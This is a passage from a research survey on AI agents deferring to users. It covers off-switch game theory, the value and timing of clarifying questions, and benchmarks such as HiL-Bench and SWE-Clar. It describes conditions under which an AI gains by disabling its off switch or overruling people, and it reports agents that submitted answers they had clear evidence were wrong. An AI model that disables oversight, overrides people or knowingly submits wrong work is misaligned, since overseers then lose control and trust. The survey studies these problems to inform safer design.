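The result holds for any belief about *U*. A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting yields the larger of *U* and 0. Acting yields *U* and switching off yields 0, so waiting is never worse than either. Since this is true for every possible value of *U*, it is also true on average. If *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average than both alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning shows why free information never lowers the value of a decision.

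Waiting benefits the agent because the user's choice depends on *U*. If lightning hit the switch half the time instead, waiting would be worth only half of $28, and the agent would do better to disable the switch.

Access to the user also lets the agent propose riskier actions. Suppose the bad outcome would cost $200 instead of $80. Sending the report without asking would then have an expected value of −$20, so an agent acting alone would do nothing and get $0. An agent that can propose and wait still has an expected value of $60. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) argues more generally that a system acting alone must be more cautious than one giving advice, because it can't rely on the person to prevent a bad decision.

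### When the person errs or the robot is certain

Suppose the user gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth $60 − $92*e*, because a mistake can either block a good report or let a bad one through. Waiting still beats sending without asking as long as *e* is below about 35%, so the agent should defer even to a rather unreliable user.

This tolerance shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that sending is worth $100, it should defer only to a user who errs less than 0.8% of the time. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect user, and loses if the user might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that shouldn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

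Their own model of error is kinder to people than a fixed error rate. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how unreliable they are, so they make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting beats the better alternative by

Δ = σ² × *E*[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here *E*[π′] is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if it were overruled at random. The robot should defer when its uncertainty, combined with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad, outweighs that loss.

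A designer who makes a robot less certain than its evidence warrants, so that it will defer, also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a robot too certain to defer to an irrational person and one too uncertain to be useful.

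Obedience can also leave the person worse off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders literally, provided its model of those preferences is good. An overconfident robot with a bad model would overrule people for the same reason, and it couldn't tell that its model was bad.

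### What the person can't see or can't convey

A rational person can still give the wrong answer because they lack information. Say the finance department has restated its revenue, and the agent has seen the new file but the user hasn't. The agent proposes changing the table, and the user refuses because the new numbers look wrong. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyzes situations where each side sees only part of what is going on, and finds that these situations give the AI new reasons to disable its off switch. In this example, the agent can easily show the user the new file, but sharing its reasons is harder if they are spread over hours of work.

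*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a different remedy. It gives the assistant a small set of separate utilities instead of relying on uncertainty to produce deference, and it proves that these are enough to keep the assistant correctable in a one-step version of the partially observable game. The drawback is presumably that the assistant will sometimes let a poorly informed user block a correct change. For a revenue table that seems acceptable, because the user can still find out about the new file and reverse the decision.

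A person may also know exactly what they want but be unable to convey it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of four blocks, two of which are already in place. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, but the robot assigns only a 30% probability to that.

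The person places a block at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone, and someone building the second shape alone would also start at the side half of the time. So the robot raises its belief in the first shape from 30% to only 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, and puts the last block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been sure of the second shape and built that. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the first shape is below one-third, the person has no move that prevents the mistake.

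Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that the person is choosing moves in order to be understood. Someone who wanted the second shape would have started on top, because only that shape has a block there, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. They prove that this works and takes little computation in games where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. A person who could say "the other one" wouldn't need any of this. Similarly, a person can have a channel to an AI agent open the whole time and still be unable to correct it, because the channel doesn't let them express the correction.

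The theory also assumes that people know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still finding out by trying several options. The robot sees which options they try but not how much they like them. People who did better on their own did not necessarily do better with the robot's help. The robot helped more when people's choices revealed what they had learned.

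### Questions that cost something

The off-switch game assumes that waiting has no cost. If proposing to send the report takes $10 worth of the user's attention, the agent's $32 gain from waiting still exceeds that cost. But an agent that is 99% sure gains only $0.80 by waiting, so under the ask-or-guess rule it should go ahead without asking. The guarantee that deferring never lowers expected value therefore fails once deferring has even a small cost. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds such a cost to the person's messages to the robot and examines how it changes the best strategy.

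This is less damaging than it looks, because the model combines asking the person a question with letting the person stop the agent, and a real agent can separate the two. The agent can skip the question and still leave the stop button working, which has almost no effect on its work until somebody presses the button.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) applies the idea behind the ask-or-guess rule to a robot that can ask the person at any point which of two actions they prefer. The robot uses all earlier answers to estimate how useful each possible question would be.

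The argument for the off switch is weaker if the agent can get the information elsewhere, such as from last year's report. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game makes the person the only source of information about the goal. If there were other sources, a robot might have reason to disable the switch, look up the answer and decide for itself.

### How often an agent has to ask

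Ideally, an agent that remembers the answers it gets could ask less and less over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when that is safe. In each of a long series of situations, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes how large that chance was. It can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, but less reliably the more the situations differ.

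The first half of the result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor in a shrinking share of situations becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of situations grows, even if the mentor would never cause one.

To see why, suppose the agent faces a million situations and asks about a thousand of them. The situations fall into 32,000 groups. In each group, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer the answer for one group from another. It has asked about at most a thousand groups, so it has to guess in nearly all situations, and it guesses wrong half the time. Each wrong guess carries at most a 1 in 64,000 chance of catastrophe, but over a million situations those risks add up, and the agent has only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

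The second half gives a more hopeful result. The example is hard because the mentor's answers follow no pattern. If they follow a rule from a family the agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, the agent can learn it here too. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's rule. It occasionally asks at random to improve the guess, and it always asks when a situation is too unlike those it has asked about. Over time, both the share of situations in which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

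They may go to zero very slowly. If *T* is the number of situations and it takes *n* numbers to describe one, the upper bound on the total number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). To halve the bound on the rate of asking, the series has to get 64 times as long when *n* = 1 and more than four trillion times as long when *n* = 10. An agent might need far fewer questions in practice. Still, describing the state of an office project takes many more than ten numbers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that such an agent will stop needing help within any realistic time.

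An agent that did nothing might avoid catastrophe, but it wouldn't be useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier positive result to agents that must also do their job well. On average, the agent comes to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even though some errors are permanent and it never gets to start over.

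Both papers require a mentor who answers every time, before the agent acts. A user on a six-hour flight can't do that, however good their judgment is. The mentor must also be good, because the agent is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's level. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no available mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent at all.

### Goals that don't stay fixed

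The mentor also follows the same rule throughout, just as θ has a single value in the assistance game. This is a known simplification. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the real problem involves several people and goals that change over time. In the pie example, once Alice has said "cherry", the robot gives apple a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by new evidence still gives zero. If she calls ten minutes later to say she would rather have apple, the ideal robot can't raise that probability.

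The usual fix is to give the goal some chance of changing at each step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference differ from one round to the next, and proves that some such settings fundamentally limit how well an assistant can learn to help.

Even a small chance of change gives the agent a reason to check again. Suppose the user answered the question about fiscal quarters at nine o'clock, and there's a 2% chance each hour that they will change their mind. By noon the chance that the answer is out of date is almost 6%, just above the 5% threshold for asking in that example. The agent would have to guess at the 2%, though, whereas a user who has changed their mind knows it and can message the agent without waiting to be asked.

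## Clarifications supplied at five points in a task

A user may also remember a missing detail and send it without being asked, but by then the agent may have done much of the work. Gulati and colleagues measured how much such a message still helps. They gave language-model agents incomplete instructions, supplied the missing detail at a set point in the task, and checked whether the agents succeeded.

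### How the experiment worked

The 84 tasks came from the collection that Pu and colleagues made by deleting details from complete instructions. The tasks belong to three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Models | Actions needed with full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Answering requests with real software tools | 36 | 4 | 6–20 |
| TheAgentCompany | Office work at a simulated software company | 30 | 3 | 6–49 |
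| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing real code | 18 | 3 | 1–121 |

An action is one tool call or one message from the agent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash ran on all three benchmarks, while DeepSeek V3.2 ran only on MCP-Atlas.

Each model did each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In the full-information condition, the agent received the original instruction. In the no-clarification condition, it received an incomplete instruction and never got the missing fact. In the other five, it started with the incomplete instruction and got the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. That number came from the same model's full-information runs. For example, if a model needed ten actions with full information, the 30% clarification arrived after its third action.

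The message read like an afterthought, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." A program simulating the user sent it, and the agent had no way to ask for it. This separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill at noticing that it needs one. Every answer was also correct and took up nobody's attention, so the results inform only the part of the ask-or-guess rule that concerns the benefit of asking.

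The user's goal didn't change during a run, either. The user had wanted a CSV file from the beginning and forgot to say so. The design therefore can't show how well agents handle a revised goal.

The score is pass@3, the share of model–task pairs in which at least one of the three tries succeeded. This is more lenient than measuring success on a single try, which is usually all that someone who delegates a task gets. An agent with a 40% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in three tries 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

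### Why a late answer should be worth less

Gulati and colleagues explain the expected decline with a short formula. Let *V*(0) be how much the agent's chance of success rises if it knows the missing fact from the start. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of its first *t* actions that depended on that fact, which they call its commitment. They assume that the agent can't undo those actions. If the answer can improve only the uncommitted share, then its value at time *t* is at most

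*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

The value can be lower than this, because fitting the new fact to the work already done may cause trouble of its own.

One task was to export data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis. The user wanted CSV, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet can open. Models that weren't told this produced JSON, a format for passing data between programs. Suppose the job takes ten actions. The first two find and read the data, and only the other eight depend on the format. On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal at the start raised average success from 0.40 to 0.80, so take *V*(0) as 0.40.

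| Message arrives after | Share of actions committed to a format | Largest possible gain | Average gain measured for goals on MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action | 0 of 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 3 actions | 1 of 3 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 5 actions | 3 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 7 actions | 5 of 7 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 9 actions | 7 of 9 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The split between two and eight actions is invented, so the comparison doesn't test the formula, but it shows how much faster the measured gains fell than they would from commitment alone in a task like this. In the actual export task, two of the three models whose runs the researchers describe had started on JSON by the midpoint and had to discard three to five actions. By the 90% point, all three had finished in the wrong format.

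The argument's weak point is its assumption that actions can't be undone. If an agent's first action depends on the format, its commitment is already 100%, so the formula gives the answer no value, even though nine actions remain and the agent could start again. The limit is sound for an email that has been sent, but much too strict for a file the agent can overwrite.

The formula also supports the approach of Wang and colleagues, whose agents do other work while they wait for an answer. Work that doesn't depend on the missing fact adds nothing to the commitment. For example, an agent that collects the sales records before it builds the quarterly table can still make full use of a late answer about fiscal quarters.

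Gulati and colleagues predicted that how long a clarification remains useful would depend on what information is missing. A missing goal affects almost everything the agent does, so the agent commits to an interpretation early. A missing input, such as which table holds the customer records, affects only the steps that use that table, and the agent may find the right table by searching.

### Goals and inputs on MCP-Atlas

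The results for goals and inputs were as follows.

| Benchmark and missing detail | No clarification | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
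| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through the task did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Learning the goal at 30% gave a quarter of the benefit, and by 70% there was none.

This curve is based on 18 model–task pairs, some of which are the same task run by different models. The drop from 0.78 to 0.50 means 14 pairs succeeded when the message came early and 9 when it came a little later. A difference of five pairs is suggestive, but it's weak evidence for a general rule about when to ask.

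The tasks are also very short. In any task of fewer than twenty actions, the 10% message arrives after the first action, and the 30% message arrives somewhere between the first action and the sixth. So the curve shows that a goal helps a great deal after one action and much less a few actions later. In the six-hour quarterly report, the 10% point would come after 36 minutes. We can only guess whether an answer would still keep nearly all its value at that point, because nobody knows whether the share of the work done matters more than the number of actions taken.

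For inputs, Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer stays useful until about the halfway point, and that its value declines more gently than for goals. The decline is gentler mostly because the possible gain was smaller. Full information raised the score by 0.24, from 0.33 to 0.57. A message sent 10% of the way through the task recovered a little over half of that gain. At 30% and at 50%, it recovered an eighth, or 0.03, which is about one of the 28 pairs. By the 30% point, inputs had lost a larger share of the available benefit than goals had.

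### The other two benchmarks

On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers kept much of their value. An agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through the task succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% without clarification. That gain was about two-thirds of the gain from full information. Late answers about inputs and constraints also helped, and those about constraints raised the success rate from 56% to 68%.

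This is probably because code is easy to change. An agent can keep rewriting its repair until it submits it, and the tests check only the final version. If so, the formula's assumption fails here, and most of the "committed" actions could still be changed.

Part of the flatness comes from the method. With full instructions, agents needed only one action for some of these tasks, so all five messages arrived together, after the first action. The researchers kept those tasks to preserve the sample size. The numbers are also noisy. For missing context, agents with full information scored 0.67 and agents with no clarification scored 0.75, which is unlikely to mean that knowing less helps. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to chance in a group of 12 pairs, and add that a fact in a separate message may be harder to overlook than the same fact inside a long instruction.

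On TheAgentCompany, the timing of a clarification had no reliable effect. The agents failed most of these tasks even with full information, so a clarification could help little at any point. When the withheld detail was a constraint, they scored zero in every condition, including the one with full information.

Some of this difficulty may come from the set-up rather than the tasks. In the study by Pu and colleagues, three of the same models solved 87% to 100% of the fully specified MCP-Atlas tasks. Here the agents with full information scored 0.80 when the tested detail was a goal but only 0.12 when it was a constraint. Different tools or stricter grading could explain the lower scores here. Agents missing the constraint also scored 0.12, so the MCP-Atlas results can't show when to supply a missing constraint.

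### Claims about late answers

In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues make the much stronger claim that any kind of answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The detailed results don't support this. They contain 22 scores for messages at 70% or 90%, covering every kind of gap on every benchmark. Twelve are above the no-clarification score, four equal it and six are below it. Five of those six are on MCP-Atlas, and three of them are lower by only 0.01. The largest shortfall, for missing context, is 0.40 compared with 0.60 without clarification, and it is based on five pairs.

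On MCP-Atlas, the earliest message gave the best result for all four kinds of gap. The body of the paper includes the statement "Earlier is always better", but the abstract presents the findings as evidence against that intuition. The claim that a clarification of the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the task also depends on MCP-Atlas, since this did not happen on SWE-Bench Pro.

The researchers ran a significance test to find the latest point at which a clarification still clearly beat none. They found one only for goals and constraints, at 30%, and only in tasks that agents consistently fail without the missing detail. They found no such point for inputs or context. With groups this small, the test could easily have missed a real benefit, so late answers may still help, but the halfway deadline for inputs lacks statistical support.

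A further argument is that the timing patterns belong to the tasks and not to particular models. The evidence is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two models' success rates rank the tasks in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and between 0.34 and 0.67 over all three benchmarks. But if the same tasks are hard for different models, their rankings will agree closely whether or not timing matters. The agreement was highest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made no reliable difference, so the correlation is better evidence that the models have difficulty with the same tasks than that the timing patterns belong to the tasks.

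The published group sizes for TheAgentCompany also add up to 130, but 30 tasks and three models make only 90 task-model pairs, and the paper assigns each pair to just one group. Anyone relying on the exact figures would need to recount them from the raw data.

The experiment still supports a sensible but modest conclusion, that an agent should confirm the goal before it starts when a task is short and the first few choices determine the rest. It does not establish a general time after which clarifications from the user stop being useful.

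### Wasted work

A late answer can lead to wasted actions even if the agent eventually succeeds. Gulati and colleagues counted how many of the actions each agent took before the message arrived were absent from its full-information run.

On TheAgentCompany, this share rose steadily from zero at the 10% point to 21.7% at the 90% point. The first steps of an office task, such as opening a browser and going to the right page, are the same whatever the user wants. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. The number of wasted actions grew faster than these percentages, because the agent had usually taken only one action by the 10% point. In a ten-action task, 52.9% of the first nine actions is nearly five. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

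The measure overstates waste. An agent told to query "the customer database" without being given the table's name will list the tables and examine their columns. These steps count as wasted because a fully informed agent would skip them, but the uninformed agent uses them to find the right table. The researchers therefore treat their figures as an upper limit.

The measure also leaves out errors that agents introduce while revising their work. In one task on TheAgentCompany, agents were halfway through a budget report when they were told that all figures should be in thousands. They rescaled the existing figures, and some introduced rounding errors or inconsistent formatting. Some of these reports earned less partial credit than reports by agents that never received the clarification.

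Still, wasted work is the more consistent of the two findings. It grew with delay on all three benchmarks, including the one where timing had no visible effect on success. If agents can redo their work easily, a user who answers late mostly loses time and computing, which is a much smaller loss than a failed task.

### When the models could ask

In a separate set of 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions whenever they liked. Each model did 100 sessions across seven tasks from TheAgentCompany, and a simulated user supplied the missing fact on request. In the instructions, the researchers warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

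GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. In sessions where GPT-5.2 asked, it asked 1.7 times on average and up to five times, while Claude never asked more than one question.

The researchers say that no model asked within the best window. Their window for goals comes from the three benchmarks combined, but the sessions all took place on TheAgentCompany, where a message at the midpoint was about as useful as one at the start. The models may well have asked too late, but these sessions don't show that the delay hurt their performance.

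GPT-5.2 asked the most questions but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. Gulati and colleagues give no success rate for Gemini, so only these two models can be compared. They hypothesize that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, but their own examples don't fit this very well. GPT-5.2 asked whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal year or of the calendar year, which an agent preparing a quarterly report ought to ask. Claude's questions were vaguer, such as what format the user would like.

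Task difficulty can also distort comparisons between sessions with and without questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, found that agents ask more often on tasks they fail even when the request is complete. Asking can therefore be correlated with failure without causing it. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude, which worked on the same seven tasks, but other differences between the models could.

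The ranking also changed in a different set-up. When Pu and colleagues gave the same three models a way to ask questions on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude in 79% and Gemini in 32%. GPT-5.2 again asked most often, but this time it also had the highest success rate.

### Questions before coding or during it

The models in these experiments date from 2025. Later work suggests that newer models still do much worse when the user leaves things out. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 48 tasks and found that success fell from 76.5% with complete instructions to 12.5% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions but broke an unstated rule every time, so none counted as a success. The agents got no replies in this test, so it can't show when a reply would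 have helped.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a newer test of timing. It uses 100 programming tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who knew the full requirements. In one version the agent asked all its questions before it started programming, and in the other it could alternate between asking and programming.

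| Share of tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Both models did much better when they had to ask all their questions before starting work. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 30 tasks only when it asked its questions first, and 7 only when it could ask along the way. Li and colleagues also tested how well the agents understood the requirements, and those that could keep asking did worse. The researchers suspect that new answers kept overturning earlier assumptions until the agent lost track of which assumptions still applied.

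This result supports settling the goal early, and it comes from much larger jobs than those in MCP-Atlas. It doesn't isolate the effect of late answers, because agents that could ask during the work could also ask at the start, and might have put off questions because they were allowed to. Being forced to ask first may also have made the agents more thorough. The two models compared are among the cheapest of the nine in the study, at about ten cents a task. The comparison didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which passed 67% of tasks when it asked first.

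The agent wrote worse software when its channel to the client stayed open throughout the work than when the channel closed before coding began. But the client's requirements were fixed, so an open channel could supply only what the agent could have learned by asking earlier. In the version that scored best, a client who changed their mind halfway would have had no way to tell the agent.

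## Whether agents ask when something is missing

An open channel can fill a gap in the instructions only if the agent notices the gap and asks. To test whether agents do this, researchers need requests they know are incomplete and someone who can supply the missing detail. Pu and colleagues make such requests with a procedure called LHAW, which deletes details from tasks and checks whether each deletion matters. Gulati and colleagues used these altered tasks to study timing.

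### Making a request incomplete

In one of the original tasks, the agent prepares a payroll. It must calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then save them in a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings".

A language model first splits the instruction into pieces and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how much damage a wrong value would do, and guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right one. The priority for removing a piece is

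criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of the attendance file has a criticality of 1. An agent could find the file by listing the folder's contents, so the name's guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The agent can't discover the required name of an output file anywhere, so that name would have a guessability of 0 and a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

The model then rewrites the instruction without the chosen piece. One version of the payroll task omits the words "to calculate the total earnings for each employee". The agent should now ask what to calculate, although a good agent might not need to, because the column heading "Total Earnings" is a strong hint.

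To find out whether a gap matters, Pu and colleagues have agents attempt each altered task, or variant, typically three times. They call a variant outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some succeed but the attempts end differently, and benign if all succeed. They discard variants that have become a different but complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" turns into "find all users". The final collection has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

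The requests in the collection were all made by deleting details. In a separate trial, replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" produced 173 outcome-critical variants, while deleting it produced 146. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to notice a missing detail than a vague one. If so, the vague requests that people often write may be harder for agents than the ones in the collection.

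### What the questions were worth

The agents attempted each variant with and without a simulated user who had the original instruction and could supply the missing detail. The results for the 100 variants from MCP-Atlas follow. Success again means that the agent completed the task at least once in three tries.

| Model | Runs in which it asked | Success with nobody to ask | Success with a simulated user | Points gained per question |
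|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

(Pu and colleagues also give 77% for Gemini 3 Pro with the user.) Asking recovered roughly half of what the agents had lost. Most of the gain came from the 50 outcome-critical variants, where success rose from 8–14% to 52–76%.

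The last column shows the gain in success divided by the number of questions asked across all 300 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions and gained 32 points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked about 500 questions, so its user had to answer more than twice as many.

Gain per question can make an agent that asks too little look better than it is. On TheAgentCompany, a simulated office, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, but it asked in only 18% of runs and its success rate rose by just 4.8 points. The ask-or-guess rule depends on the value of the next question, which can be roughly estimated from another experiment. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and its average partial credit rose by 16.7 points. When it was told the user was sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6 points.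 The first 124 questions therefore added about 0.13 points each, and the next 142 about 0.06. Those extra questions might be worth asking a colleague at the next desk but not someone in a meeting.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the code-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% when it had a user to ask, while the other three models changed by between −1 and 4 points. The 22-point gain probably overstates how much having a user helped. Without a user, GPT-5.2 passed all 69 divergent and benign variants and none of the 31 outcome-critical ones, as one would expect if its own failures had determined the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical variants without asking anything. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time fails three tries in a row 34% of the time, so GPT-5.2 might have solved some of the 31 if it had tried again, even with nobody to ask.

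Pu and colleagues also told the agents that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. An agent without that warning might ask less often.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Sometimes an agent can't see that a detail is missing until it has started working. A user might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races, and the agent may find that nothing defines "quick" only after it searches the database.

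In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five such gaps, which they call blockers, into each of 300 tasks, half of them code repairs and half database queries. Of the blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones. Human reviewers rejected blockers that an agent could guess or look up.

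In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could examine the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. This complicates Li and colleagues' finding that agents wrote better software when they had to ask all their questions before coding. Both results are consistent with an agent that examines the material, asks its questions, and then starts building.

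HiL-Bench penalizes needless questions as well as missed blockers. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers. The first row below is an example from Trinh and colleagues.

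| Questions asked | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% | 57% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

An agent that floods the user with questions can't score well. But the score gives needless questions and missed blockers equal weight, regardless of their consequences. Every blocker has to be resolved to complete the task, so only the agent in the last row could complete it, yet that agent scores just ten points more than the one that asked two questions. The ask-or-guess rule would favor the agent in the last row much more strongly if failing the task had serious consequences.

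Trinh and colleagues therefore report success separately, again counting at least one success in three tries.

| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, must ask | Ask-F1 | Code tasks, all details given | Code tasks, must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 22% | 67% | 2% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 32% | 67% | 1% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 45% | 85% | 5% | 41% |
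| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 58% | 69% | 9% | 30% |

The all-or-nothing design accounts for part of this drop. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent blockers would resolve all four only 14% of the time. But the models also asked questions poorly, in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although these tasks had an average of four blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6, but only 36% of its questions concerned a blocker.

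Agents did not always ask when they noticed a problem. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify the failed database runs. In eight of 20 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 had someone to ask but pursued the wrong objective, it submitted its answer despite having clear evidence that the answer was wrong. In another run, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column called "economic_resilience" even though, according to the documentation, the database had no such column.

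### The newest models

The best score on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* was still around 30% in May, according to *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026). Meta's Muse Wonder now has the top score on the leaderboard, 79.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra has 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon has 62.0%. GPT-5.4 is near the bottom with 9.7%.

The ranking doesn't label its score, but it appears to be the success rate, because the weakest models' figures match the success rates in the original paper. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38%, up from 24% in the paper. Two-thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers could have trained on them. Still, changes to the test seem unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the best models now come close to the 80% to 90% that earlier models reached when given all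 the details. The ranking doesn't include Ask-F1 for the new models, so they may have improved partly by asking more needless questions.

Agents in HiL-Bench are also told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they get stuck. In *PersonaCUABench*, which is closer to ordinary use, a language model plays 44 people who request tasks in their own words and answer questions in character. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, completed an average of 69% of the requirements with the original instructions, but 44% with a persona's version. They asked 609 questions in all, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% concerned something the user had left out.

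Asking more questions would not have solved the whole problem. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss. In 60% of the cases where agents lost points, they had acted on a requirement the user mentioned but got it wrong.

Huang and colleagues estimate that fully answering the questions agents already ask would let the agents finish more work but would leave most violations of unstated rules in place. They also found that how often agents asked varied more with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, than with the model. Developers may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

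### Training agents to ask

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete bug reports before a separate agent starts on the repair. They first looked at which missing details were most closely linked to failure. Error messages ranked highest, although the estimates were too uncertain to make the ranking firm. They also compared questions that users could and couldn't answer. For example, a user can share a stack trace, the record of where a program crashed, but probably can't say in what order the program's internal components run.

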